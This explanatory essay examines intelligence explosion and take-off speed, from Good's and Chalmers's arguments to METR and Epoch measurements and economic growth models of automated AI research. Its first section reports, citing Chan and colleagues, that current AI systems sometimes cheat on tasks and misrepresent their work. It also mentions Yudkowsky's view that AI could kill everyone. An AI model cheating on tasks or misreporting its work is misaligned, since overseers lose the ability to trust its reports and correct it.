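# Intelligence explosion and take-off speed: from thought experiments to measurement

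## What an intelligence explosion and take-off speed are

An intelligence explosion is a hypothesised feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI, making progress ever faster. Take-off speed is how quickly, in calendar time, AI gets from one stated capability milestone to a much higher one. The mathematician I. J. Good named the intelligence explosion in 1965, arguing that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. For decades, people debated both ideas mostly through thought experiments. Since about 2025, AI systems have done enough of the work inside AI companies for researchers to start measuring their effect.

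AI progress depends on computing power ("compute"), data, algorithms, and the researchers and engineers who find better ways to use them. Better algorithms can substitute for compute by reducing the amount needed to reach a given capability. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of that amount, so it triples if a new training method reaches last year's capability with a third of the compute.

AI can now do part of the work of AI research, which creates a feedback loop. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain that better AI systems act as a larger and faster research staff, which then produces still better systems. This staff could become very large because a company can run many copies of a model. Chan and colleagues estimate that if models reached expert level at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's do,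 one leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. The estimate depends heavily on these assumptions. According to the same paper, current systems write most of the code at the companies that build them, but they also sometimes cheat on tasks, misrepresent their work and fail to debug problems that experienced researchers can solve.

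The loop can also run through hardware, with AI designing better chips, or through money, with revenue from better models paying for more chips. Both routes are slower because factories have to make the chips, while a company can use a software improvement almost at once. So most of the argument about a very fast take-off concerns software alone, on a roughly fixed stock of chips.

### Three claims that people run together

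"AI is improving itself" can mean that AI speeds up AI research, that the acceleration sustains itself, or that AI capability grows at a runaway pace. Evidence for a weaker claim doesn't settle a stronger one, though people often present it as if it did.

Whether AI speeds up research is a question about uplift, the factor by which AI assistance multiplies the output or speed of the people or organisation using it. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, uses the word in almost the same sense, for the productivity people gain from working with AI tools. Uplift depends greatly on whose output one measures. Suppose coding takes up half of a research project and AI makes the coding four times faster. The project still takes 62.5% of its former time, so an uplift of 4 for the programmer is an uplift of 1.6 for the project, or less if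 there is then a delay in getting compute.

Self-sustaining acceleration is a much stronger claim. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it as AI systems being enough to accelerate progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs, such as human staff and training compute. This condition matters because AI companies have been multiplying their staff and compute for years, and progress that speeds up because budgets grow is little evidence of whether the loop could sustain itself.

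A hypothetical example shows how AI can speed up research while progress still slows. Suppose a company's staff and compute stay fixed, each generation of its models is an equal step up in capability, and the first generation takes 12 months. Ideas get harder to find, so each generation needs 50% more research work than the one before. Without help from AI, the next two generations would take 18 and 27 months. If each new generation of AI makes the staff 20% faster than the previous one did, they take 15 months and just under 19. Progress still slows, even though AI speeds up the research by more each time. If the figure is 80% instead of 20%, the generations take 12, 10, 8.3 and 6.9 months, and the acceleration sustains itself.

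Chips are a real example of a feedback loop that slows. Better chips run better chip-design software, but the semiconductor industry has needed ever more research effort to keep up its pace. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues formalize the condition under which AI's help with research outpaces the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Their calculation, which they describe as very rough, puts today's feedback below that threshold but strengthening. They also point out that a company could automate all its research and still see progress fade if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough or some other input ran short.

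If the company whose generations take 12, 10, 8.3 and 6.9 months kept shortening them at that rate forever, infinitely many generations would fit into six years, and capability would go to infinity at the end of that time. Cunningham and colleagues define "intelligence explosion" in this strict sense, as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. But suppose that no generation can take less than three months, because the training run alone takes that long. (Chan and colleagues note that training runs can currently take three months or more.) The company then reaches that floor at its ninth generation, a little over four and a half years in. Its self-sustaining acceleration stops there, and it produces four generations a year from then on.

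Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, proves the general version of this. If each trip round the loop takes at least some minimum time, capability can't reach infinity in finite time, however large a step each generation makes. It may still grow faster than any exponential, provided the steps keep growing quickly enough. Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. A model that produces one must stop matching reality before that point, possibly after a very large rise in capability.

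The looser sense is therefore the one worth arguing about. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration, driven by AI, that compresses advances that would otherwise take years into months or less. The imaginary company is a borderline case by that definition, since it ends up making as much progress each year as it used to make in four.

An acceleration can also end for reasons unrelated to training time. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level routines that do a model's arithmetic on a chip. If kernels already run at 50% efficiency, AI research can at most double that. AI may also greatly improve one part of the training process while another part, which it can't improve, limits overall progress. They call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt".

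The gains may also be narrow. AI could improve very fast at problems where a computer can check the answer, such as making code run more efficiently, and this might be enough to keep the loop going inside a company. But it might not bring similar progress in work where success is hard to check, in which case algorithmic efficiency would keep accelerating while most of the economy saw no comparable gains.

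### When, and how fast afterwards

A timeline is a forecast of when a stated capability will arrive. It doesn't cover take-off speed, which is how fast things move after that.

Two milestones from the scenario forecast *AI 2027* illustrate the difference between timelines and take-off speed (quoted in Cunningham 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). A "superhuman coder" can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. "Artificial superintelligence" is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Two forecasters might both expect the superhuman coder in January 2029, but one expects superintelligence in January 2030 and the other in January 2039. They have the same timeline for the coder, but their take-off speeds differ by a factor of ten. A third forecaster, who expects the coder in 2035 and superintelligence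 in 2036, has a late timeline and a fast take-off.

Take-off speed and the starting date are related, though. If AI already speeds up research before it reaches the starting milestone, the same feedback that would make take-off fast also makes it start earlier.

Take-off speed depends on the milestones used to measure it, and people have chosen very different ones. In a 2018 essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano used world output. He called take-off slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. A doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. The economist Robin Hanson wrote in 2008 that the world economy was doubling about every 15 years, so even Christiano's "slow" take-off would be a drastic break with economic history. The economic test can also give a different answer from one based on AI milestones.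 If superintelligence arrived a year after the superhuman coder but took another decade to show up in world output, one person could call the take-off fast and another could call it slow while agreeing on what happened.

### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

"Recursive self-improvement" is the usual name for the loop, and it causes more confusion than any other term in the subject. In July 2026 METR, an organisation that assesses risks from the most advanced AI systems, published a short note on the problem by two of its researchers, who also co-wrote the economics paper above. They write that everyone agrees the term refers to feedback from the capabilities of models to the improvement of models. Some people, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply it to any such feedback. Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough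 to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic reserve it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy.

A company can have recursive self-improvement in one of these senses but not another. If AI writes most of its code and people choose what to work on, it meets Karpathy's definition but not Favaro and Clark's. A company whose AI built each successor unaided, but took longer each time, would meet Favaro and Clark's definition but not Lambert's. Even one person's usage can shift. In his newsletter of June 2026, Clark separated a "maximalist" version, in which AI designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies' productivity begins to compound.

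Academic usage is no more consistent. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers for *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and complain that terms such as "self-refine" and "self-play" conflate fundamentally different ambitions. A system that revises its own answer before showing it to the user is very different from one that carries out AI research. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" very inclusively, for everything from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and counts cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the "self" is purely structural, so the loop does not require a single program to rewrite its own code and can consist of one model helping people build a different model.

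METR's two researchers responded by dropping the term for technical purposes and asking instead how strong the feedback is, and whether it is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. That seems right. The term does the least harm when it is used broadly to mean AI systems helping to develop better AI systems, as long as its users state separately how much of the work AI does and whether progress is speeding up as a result.

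### Two measures of capability

Measuring whether progress is speeding up requires a scale with no upper limit. Scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, soon approach 100%, and then they no longer show which new models are better. Two measures that avoid this problem come up constantly in the debate.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper by METR researchers, introduced the time horizon, which measures an AI model's ability by how long tasks take people. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and records how long each task takes. It then runs the model several times on each task and fits a curve for how its chance of success falls as the human time increases. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR would expect a model with a two-hour horizon to succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled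 person two hours.

The two hours are how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model works alone, and models usually finish much faster. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so the figure doesn't cover all two-hour work. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, compares the human standard to a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. In a note from METR (2026), one of the measure's main authors warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation, because an AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, each of which takes a person longer to sort out. Estimating uplift from a time horizon requires other data on how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and writing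 code themselves.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score per model. Its statistical method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. If enough models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model can be estimated together, and a good result on a hard benchmark then counts for more. The units are arbitrary, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with others. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150, and there is no maximum. A gain of ten points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, so the index can be used to check whether progress is speeding up. Faults in the benchmarks also affect the index, for example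 when developers tune their models to do well on them.

Both measures show what models can do on tests, not how fast an AI company's research is going. A rise in either could come from bigger budgets as easily as from the loop.

### Which premises can now be measured

Good could only assert that a sufficiently intelligent machine would design better ones and that the process would then continue. His claim rests on several premises, and only some of them can be measured. Researchers can directly test whether AI can do the tasks that make up AI research. They can also test whether it makes a whole company's research faster, though this is harder. They can estimate from historical data whether the gains outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, but those data come from a period in which people did nearly all the research. Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether a shortage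 of compute would stall the process, and they know of no data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate. Nobody can observe in advance how the process would behave once AI is far more capable than it is today.

METR's two researchers say the most uncertain relationship in their model is how much an increase in AI capabilities speeds up algorithmic progress. The process is a feedback loop only because of this relationship.

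## Thought experiments about self-improving machines

Good's argument takes this relationship for granted. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that many authors date to 1965, writes mostly about memory, meaning and assemblies of brain cells. The explosion gets one short paragraph, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
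2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine is better than any person at designing machines.
4. So it could design a machine better than itself.
5. The better machine could do the same in turn, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

Most of this is sound. If designing machines is an intellectual activity, then a machine that beats everyone at all such activities beats everyone at design. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), explains why it could also improve on itself. People designed it, so it can't be better than the best machine people can design, and a better designer can beat that. (This fails if people have already hit a ceiling on how intelligent a machine can be, but that would be quite a coincidence.)

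An explosion doesn't follow from Good's premises, though. It requires the rate of improvement to rise, and the premises establish only that each machine could design a better one, not how much better or how quickly. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% gain in intelligence that leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in that series designs a better one, as Good supposed, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point. The gains could also stay the same size while each takes longer than the last.

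The argument also provides almost no way to predict an intelligence explosion in advance, because it starts with a machine that already outperforms everyone at every intellectual task and doesn't cover what weaker machines would do first. Chalmers notes that Good expected the ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Good had no measurements of how a machine's ability to design its successor would change as machines became more intelligent, so his claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow was far too strong.

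### Are smarter machines proportionately better designers?

Chalmers's own, more careful version uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. He allows for "defeaters", such as a war, a ban or disinclination, that would stop intelligent systems from using their ability to create others.

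He calls the proportionality thesis the most crucial assumption. It holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose people can build a system δ times as intelligent as themselves, with δ greater than 1. If the highest intelligence a system can create rises at least in proportion to its own, this system can build one at least δ times as intelligent as itself, and n generations multiply intelligence by at least δⁿ. With δ at 1.1, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase.

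If each of the 49 generations takes a year, intelligence grows by 10% a year for half a century, which still isn't an acceleration. Chalmers gets the speed from a separate premise, that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than brains. He also describes a more extreme "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and then computer programs take over processor design. Their first doubling takes two years, but they then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, though factories couldn't deliver new chips that fast.

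Chalmers offers little evidence for the proportionality thesis. He argues that the gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet Turing's designs led to the computer and the average person's would lead to nothing of importance. But a comparison between two people can't show whether the thirtieth machine in a series will find it as easy to improve on itself as the third did. Chalmers concedes that diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion. He later replied to 26 commentaries on his paper and was mildly disappointed that none had focused on the proportionality thesis.

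The most useful part of Chalmers's paper today is his answer to people who doubt that "intelligence" is a single quantity. He says the argument doesn't need that assumption if systems with some specific ability can create systems with more of it. For example, better programmers may be able to create systems that program better still. He leaves open whether other abilities, such as doing science, would improve along with programming. He also notes that the process needn't begin at human level in principle, though he wasn't sure that any less intelligent system could start it.

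In this form the argument predicts that, before superintelligence, observers will see a series of systems that each help build the next, with gains in programming ability that don't shrink at each step. In 2010 nobody had such a series to examine.

### Fizzle or runaway

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", went further. According to a wiki summary of his 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he argued that when a process good at developing other processes is applied to itself, it should either flatline or "FOOM", his word for sudden runaway improvement. He thought progress at anything like a human pace was extremely unlikely. The intuition is that progress stays steady only if the returns to self-improvement fall almost exactly between the level at which progress dies out and the level at which it runs away.

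This is reasonable for a closed loop, in which AI improves itself without human help, but at AI companies people keep making improvements too. Suppose each human improvement lets AI add another half as large, then another a quarter as large, and so on. Each series fizzles out after doubling the original gain, but people keep starting new ones, so the company progresses steadily at twice its old pace. An open loop like this can therefore remain for years between the two outcomes that Yudkowsky thought likely.

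Yudkowsky also expected a sudden jump. A reader's comment on his post *Hard Takeoff* quotes his prediction of a discontinuity at the point where an AI understands how to do AI theory as human researchers do. The Alignment Forum's entry *Recursive Self-Improvement* lists further reasons he gave for an abrupt rise. Existing hardware may be capable of far more than current software achieves with it, and a system may encounter a series of very easy problems. He also cited evolution, noting that human brains differ fairly little in design from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans can build nuclear plants.

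On this view, there may be very few signs beforehand. In a later exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky said he mainly expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until AI killed everyone. Such a view is hard to test before the event, and continued normality gives it little support, since people who expect no explosion predict the same thing.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more ability a system gains by putting computing power and better algorithms back into improving itself. He proposed that each side of the debate write down its return-on-investment curves and state which ones history had already ruled out. This made the debate about measurable quantities rather than intuitions, though in 2013 hardly anyone had tried to measure them.

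In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the same question as a ratio. The rate at which a system's intelligence rises equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Doubling the optimization power doubles the rate if recalcitrance stays constant, but leaves it unchanged if recalcitrance also doubles. Bostrom emphasized a "crossover", after which the system itself supplies most of the effort, so that each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, reports that he calls a take-off slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days.

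Bostrom's ratio is close to true by definition, because anything that slows the process counts as recalcitrance. It can't be tested until someone measures recalcitrance independently, and Bostrom had no such measurement. Researchers can still use the ratio as a reason to watch AI's share of the design effort, which should pass half before the system drives its own improvement.

Thorstad (2022) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the hypothesis rests on scientifically implausible growth assumptions, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom overcomes the case for scepticism. He is right that both give little support for the crucial growth assumption. But this doesn't show that returns to self-improvement run out early, which is a claim that needs measurement just as much.

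### One machine or a whole economy

Hanson thought Yudkowsky was wrong about how tools improve. In 2008 blog posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he imagined a company called UberTool. Its tools help improve one another, and it keeps the improvements to itself, planning to emerge with costs so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement do happen but usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

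Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart had seen the right technology years before almost everyone else and had a skilled team working on it. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Their tools don't seem to have made them radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson thinks this is because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

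Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He put most weight on "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. A mouse makes an engineer a little faster but no cleverer, whereas an AI that improves AI makes the engineer itself cleverer. This difference weakens Engelbart as a precedent, but it doesn't answer the point about small insights, because a cleverer engineer may still need thousands of them.

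*Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) describes two modes of economic growth. In the familiar slow mode, people's impatience limits investment, because they want a good return for waiting. In the fast mode, only the world's wealth limits investment. Hanson read historical trends as suggesting a switch to the fast mode in roughly a century and a half. His disagreement with Yudkowsky was mostly about whether one small team could get far ahead of everyone else.

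If Hanson is right, we should see many firms improving AI together, ideas leaking between them, no firm staying far ahead for long, and growth across the whole economy. His argument depends on how "lumpy" AI design is, meaning how much of its progress comes from a few crucial choices rather than many small ones. He had historical analogies for lumpiness but no measurement of it in AI.

### What the world would look like just before

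In 2018, Christiano gave the gradualist view a condition that people could check, namely that world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he says the disagreement is about what happens before anyone builds powerful general AI. He expects weaker systems to have radically transformed the world by then. He reasons that before there is an incredibly intelligent AI there will probably be a slightly worse one, and people will already be using it for nearly everything it can do. He still gave a fast take-off about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

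A comment on the forum post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, so that world output is simply human output plus AI output. Suppose human output stays at 100 and AI output multiplies by a fixed factor every year. The result then depends heavily on the factor:

| Yearly growth of AI output | World output over the four years before the first one-year doubling | Result of Christiano's test |
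|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 105 to 300 | Slow |
| 3 times | 101 to 200 | Fast, by a hair |
| 4 times | 100 to 150 | Fast |

Even in the slow case, AI goes from producing a twentieth of what people produce to producing twice as much within four years. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, another forum post, objects to the name because Christiano's "slow" means smooth, and a smooth take-off could finish at an earlier date than one that starts late and then jumps.

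Yudkowsky disputed that a slightly worse AI would be nearly as useful. An AI with 95% of the technology might have far less than 10% of the effect, just as chimpanzees are similar to humans but have had far less effect on the world. Regulation could also keep a useful system's effects from appearing in economic statistics: designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day does little if approval takes most of a year. Christiano replied to the chimpanzee example that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for economic usefulness, while AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so usefulness should rise more smoothly.

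He has a good point about incentives, and companies do sell partly capable AI on a large scale. But his argument depends on economic effects following capability closely, and he had no measurement of how closely they do. World output hasn't come near a four-year doubling, so his test has no result yet.

### From a program rewriting itself to agents in a company

In older thought experiments, an AI reads its own source code, finds improvements and rewrites itself. Some people in the 2008 discussions supposed that an AI that understood every line of its code would not need trial and error. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* objected that a working AI's code would probably be small and already well optimised, and that the "mind" itself would come from a learning process.

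The commenter was largely right. A current model's abilities lie in a vast number of numerical settings produced by training, and nobody knows how to make the model more intelligent by reading and editing them. So AI improves AI indirectly. Inside a company's research process, many copies of a model work as agents, using software tools over a series of steps to write code, run experiments and analyse results. People still choose much of what to work on. The company then trains a new model, which joins the work.

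This removes most of the reason to expect a take-off lasting minutes or days, since each round of improvement has to wait for experiments and a training run. Good's premise that design is an intellectual activity is true but incomplete, because AI research also depends on finding out what works, and even a very intelligent researcher can't have an experiment's result before someone runs it.

On the other hand, the new mechanism can start much earlier, because a company can hand over one research task at a time, whereas Good's process required a machine that surpassed everyone at everything. Chalmers mentions in a footnote that Solomonoff discussed a "population explosion" of artificial researchers. This fits present AI companies, which run many copies of a model, better than the speed explosion does. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines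 the software-only version of this loop.

Chalmers's argument needs almost no revision, since it never required a system to edit itself. His proportionality thesis now applies to a whole research organisation, and the question is whether a better model helps the company make a proportionately better successor. Hanson's point about thousands of small insights also still holds, but it is no longer clearly a reason to expect gradual growth. If one company's agents can find those insights by themselves, the company has its own version of the large community that Engelbart lacked. Otherwise, it still depends on everyone else.

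Yudkowsky's discontinuity is harder to judge. AI began helping with research well before it could do AI theory as well as good researchers. This is some evidence for a gradual start, but not much evidence about what happens once AI can do the theory.

### What the "self" is

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. He argues that today's agents are many instances of the same training, while a recursive process needs variety in its input. Without it, the agents converge on the same tasks and the signal degrades, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. The process also needs something to replace human judgement in deciding what counts as an improvement. Automatic checks do this well for code, but a model can't yet produce equally good signals for every part of the work. Salvaggio points to an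 experiment in which agents handled the engineering of a research project but kept pursuing approaches that had clearly failed.

Part of this objection is only about the name. Chalmers's argument needs each system to create a more capable one, but the two don't have to be the same system. The microphone comparison also assumes that nothing new enters the loop. An AI company's research takes in new data, ideas from its staff and the results of experiments. A failed training run, for example, gives the agents information that no copy of the model had before.

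But Salvaggio's point about variety matters for the population argument. A thousand copies of one model may propose much the same experiments and miss the same mistakes, whereas a thousand human researchers bring different training and hunches. If so, the last nine hundred copies would add far less than nine times as much as the first hundred. A company can vary the copies' instructions, give them different information or mix in other models, but how much this helps is an empirical question. Salvaggio calls the problem very different from running a swarm of agents on tasks that a computer can grade, though he doesn't call it impossible.

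## Mathematical models of the feedback loop

A thousand copies of one model may do much less than a thousand times the research of a single copy. Economists have the same problem with human researchers, and they have a symbol for it. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation that relates research effort to technological progress, and most recent models of an intelligence explosion start from it:

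dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, which for AI usually means algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. L is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda), which is between 0 and 1, measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, they make only 41% more, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder research gets as the easy discoveries run out. (Full versions of the equation also have a constant in front, which only sets the units.)

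Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

growth rate = L^λ ÷ A^β

If the staff is fixed and β is above zero, growth slows as A rises. With β at 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate. A company can compensate by hiring. Suppose it doubles its research effort, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. The growth rate falls back to its old level once A^β has also risen by a factor of 2^λ, which happens when A has risen by a factor of 2^(λ/β). So one doubling of effort offsets the slowdown from λ/β doublings of efficiency. This ratio, λ/β, is r, the returns to research.

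Researchers can estimate r without knowing λ or β. If efficiency and effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

### When AI does the research

Now suppose AI can do all the research. Forethought makes this assumption in its analysis of the software-only loop, which starts with AI systems that can replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Research effort then depends on how many copies the company can run. That number is its computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, so L = C × A. Putting this into the last equation gives:

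growth rate = C^λ × A^(λ−β)

A higher A now speeds up research by enlarging the AI workforce, but it also slows research down because the easy discoveries have already been made. With C fixed, the first effect is stronger if λ > β, or equivalently r > 1, and progress then keeps accelerating without more chips or people.

Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes how people usually apply this result. If algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown, the returns are strong enough for an explosion once better algorithms themselves supply the research effort. (The letter r can mislead here. Ord uses it for the whole exponent on A in the equation for dA/dt, which is 1 + λ − β. His r and the ratio λ/β are different numbers, but they pass 1 at the same point.)

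If β is 1, for example, λ equals r and the growth rate is proportional to A^(r−1). Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(r−1), so each doubling takes q = 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take 6 × (1 + q + q² + … + q⁹) months, which equals 6 × (q¹⁰ − 1) ÷ (q − 1) unless q is 1.

- For r = 0.7, q is 2^0.3, or about 1.231, and q¹⁰ is 2³, or 8. The total is 6 × 7 ÷ 0.231, which is about 182 months.
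- For r = 1, q is 1 and every doubling takes six months, so the total is 60 months.
- For r = 1.3, q is about 0.812 and q¹⁰ is one eighth. The total is 6 × 0.875 ÷ 0.188, which is about 28 months.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Tenth doubling | 39 months | 6 months | 0.9 months |
| All ten doublings | 182 months | 60 months | 28 months |

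Ten doublings make the algorithms about a thousand times as efficient. This takes 15 years with r at 0.7 and a little over two years with r at 1.3. In the second case, efficiency in the equation becomes infinite after 32 months, because all the later doublings together take four more months.

The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and β affects how sharply it does so. If β is 0.5 instead of 1, ten doublings take about 100 months with r at 0.7 and 39 months with r at 1.3. Estimates of r from historical data fall on both sides of 1, so they don't yet show which column of the table is most accurate.

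### A large speed-up with r below 1

The parameter r determines how the pace of progress changes after AI takes over the research. The initial pace depends on how much research effort the company gains when automation arrives, though people often treat r as if it determined that too.

Suppose a company's algorithms double in efficiency every six months while people do the research and the company keeps hiring. Then AI takes over the research, and research effort rises by a factor of 27. With λ at 0.7, this makes progress about ten times faster, so the next doubling takes 0.6 months. With β at 1, r is 0.7 and each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before. The company still gets 8.3 doublings in the first year, compared with two a year before automation. It gets 2.9 in the second year and 1.8 in the third, when progress is slower than it was with a growing human staff.

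This is a "fizzle" in the mathematical sense, but the company makes two years' worth of progress in the first three and a half months, so it might well qualify as an intelligence explosion in the looser sense.

A technical note on the Alignment Forum makes the same point with a fuller model. According to the blog post *Unbundling the intelligence explosion*, with r set to 0.7 and the other parameters at the note's median estimates, the model still produced 3.5 years of progress in the first year after full automation, without any growth in compute. The result depends on those other parameters, particularly the initial speed-up, which Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also treats as separate from r. But whatever their values, evidence that r is below 1 isn't evidence that automating AI research would change little.

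### The loop as a chain of elasticities

The equation L = C × A assumes that more efficient algorithms turn directly into more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues split this process into steps that can be measured separately. They draw it as a diagram of arrows, each with an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input.

The main loop has two steps. More efficient algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models speed up the discovery of better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of the two elasticities. If a 1% gain in efficiency makes models 0.5% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability raises the rate of algorithmic improvement by 0.8%, the strength of the loop is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. Because the elasticities multiply, one weak step makes the whole loop weak.

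There is also a direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones, which in Jones's equation has an elasticity of 1 − β. This effect and the main loop add up to the total elasticity:

- If the total is below 1, the growth rate falls as algorithms improve, and progress slows down.
- If the total is exactly 1, growth is exponential.
- If the total is above 1, the growth rate rises, and the acceleration sustains itself.

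With a direct effect of 0.7, the hypothetical loop above has a total of 1.1, so progress accelerates. If the second arrow weakened from 0.8 to 0.5, the total would be 0.95 and progress would slow. The earlier condition is the special case in which AI does all the research and effort is proportional to A. The total is then 1 − β + λ, which is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β.

An advantage of this approach is that it requires only the current elasticities, not the full formula for how people, AI and computing power combine to produce research. Cunningham and colleagues think that formula is far from obvious, because it depends on how AI and human researchers differ and on how much extra intelligence helps, and both are poorly understood. The drawback is that the elasticities may be very different a year later.

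The elasticities will probably fall if some input becomes scarce. If AI can do every part of research except judging which ideas are worth pursuing, better models will speed up research less and less while the number of good judges stays the same. A shortage of computing power for experiments could also weaken the effect of better models on research, and a shortage of training data or training compute could weaken the effect of better algorithms on capability. How much a shortage matters depends on whether the inputs are complements, which are needed together, or substitutes, which can replace each other.

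On the other hand, an elasticity can rise. As AI does a larger share of the research, each further improvement will probably increase the company's output more. So a measurement below the threshold today doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration later.

### Narrow gains and growth spurts

To model the possibility that AI improves mainly at AI research, Cunningham and colleagues build a version with two capabilities, a narrow one that feeds back into AI research and a broad one that produces economic output. Only the narrow capability appears in the condition for algorithms to keep accelerating.

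For broad capability to accelerate too, it must keep benefiting from the gains in algorithms. Suppose the total elasticity of the research loop is 1.2, so algorithms are improving at a rising rate, but each 1% improvement in algorithms also reduces the elasticity of broad capability to further improvements by 0.3%. The sum of 1.2 and −0.3 is 0.9, which is below 1, so broad capability grows ever more slowly while the research loop keeps accelerating. This could happen if broad capability needs data that better algorithms can't supply. The authors call the clean division a strong simplification, since coding and much of mathematics would probably share in a "narrow" acceleration, and a research system might discover a better way of learning that carries over to everything else.

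Another version of the model shows how a growth spurt runs out. Suppose training has two necessary parts that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only the second part. Cutting that part's compute by a factor of ten reduces the total from 100 units to 55, so efficiency rises by 82%. Cutting it by another factor of ten reduces the total to 50.5, and efficiency rises by only 9%. Overall efficiency can at most double unless the first part also improves.

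Such growth spurts are most likely where checking results takes few resources. Making a finished model cheaper to run is one example. Designing a new architecture is harder because checking it takes more resources. During a spurt, a company might see all the signs of a self-sustaining acceleration and be right, for the time being, that one is under way. To tell how long it will last, the company would need to know which parts of the process AI is improving and what share of the total resources those parts use.

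### Loops through money and other industries

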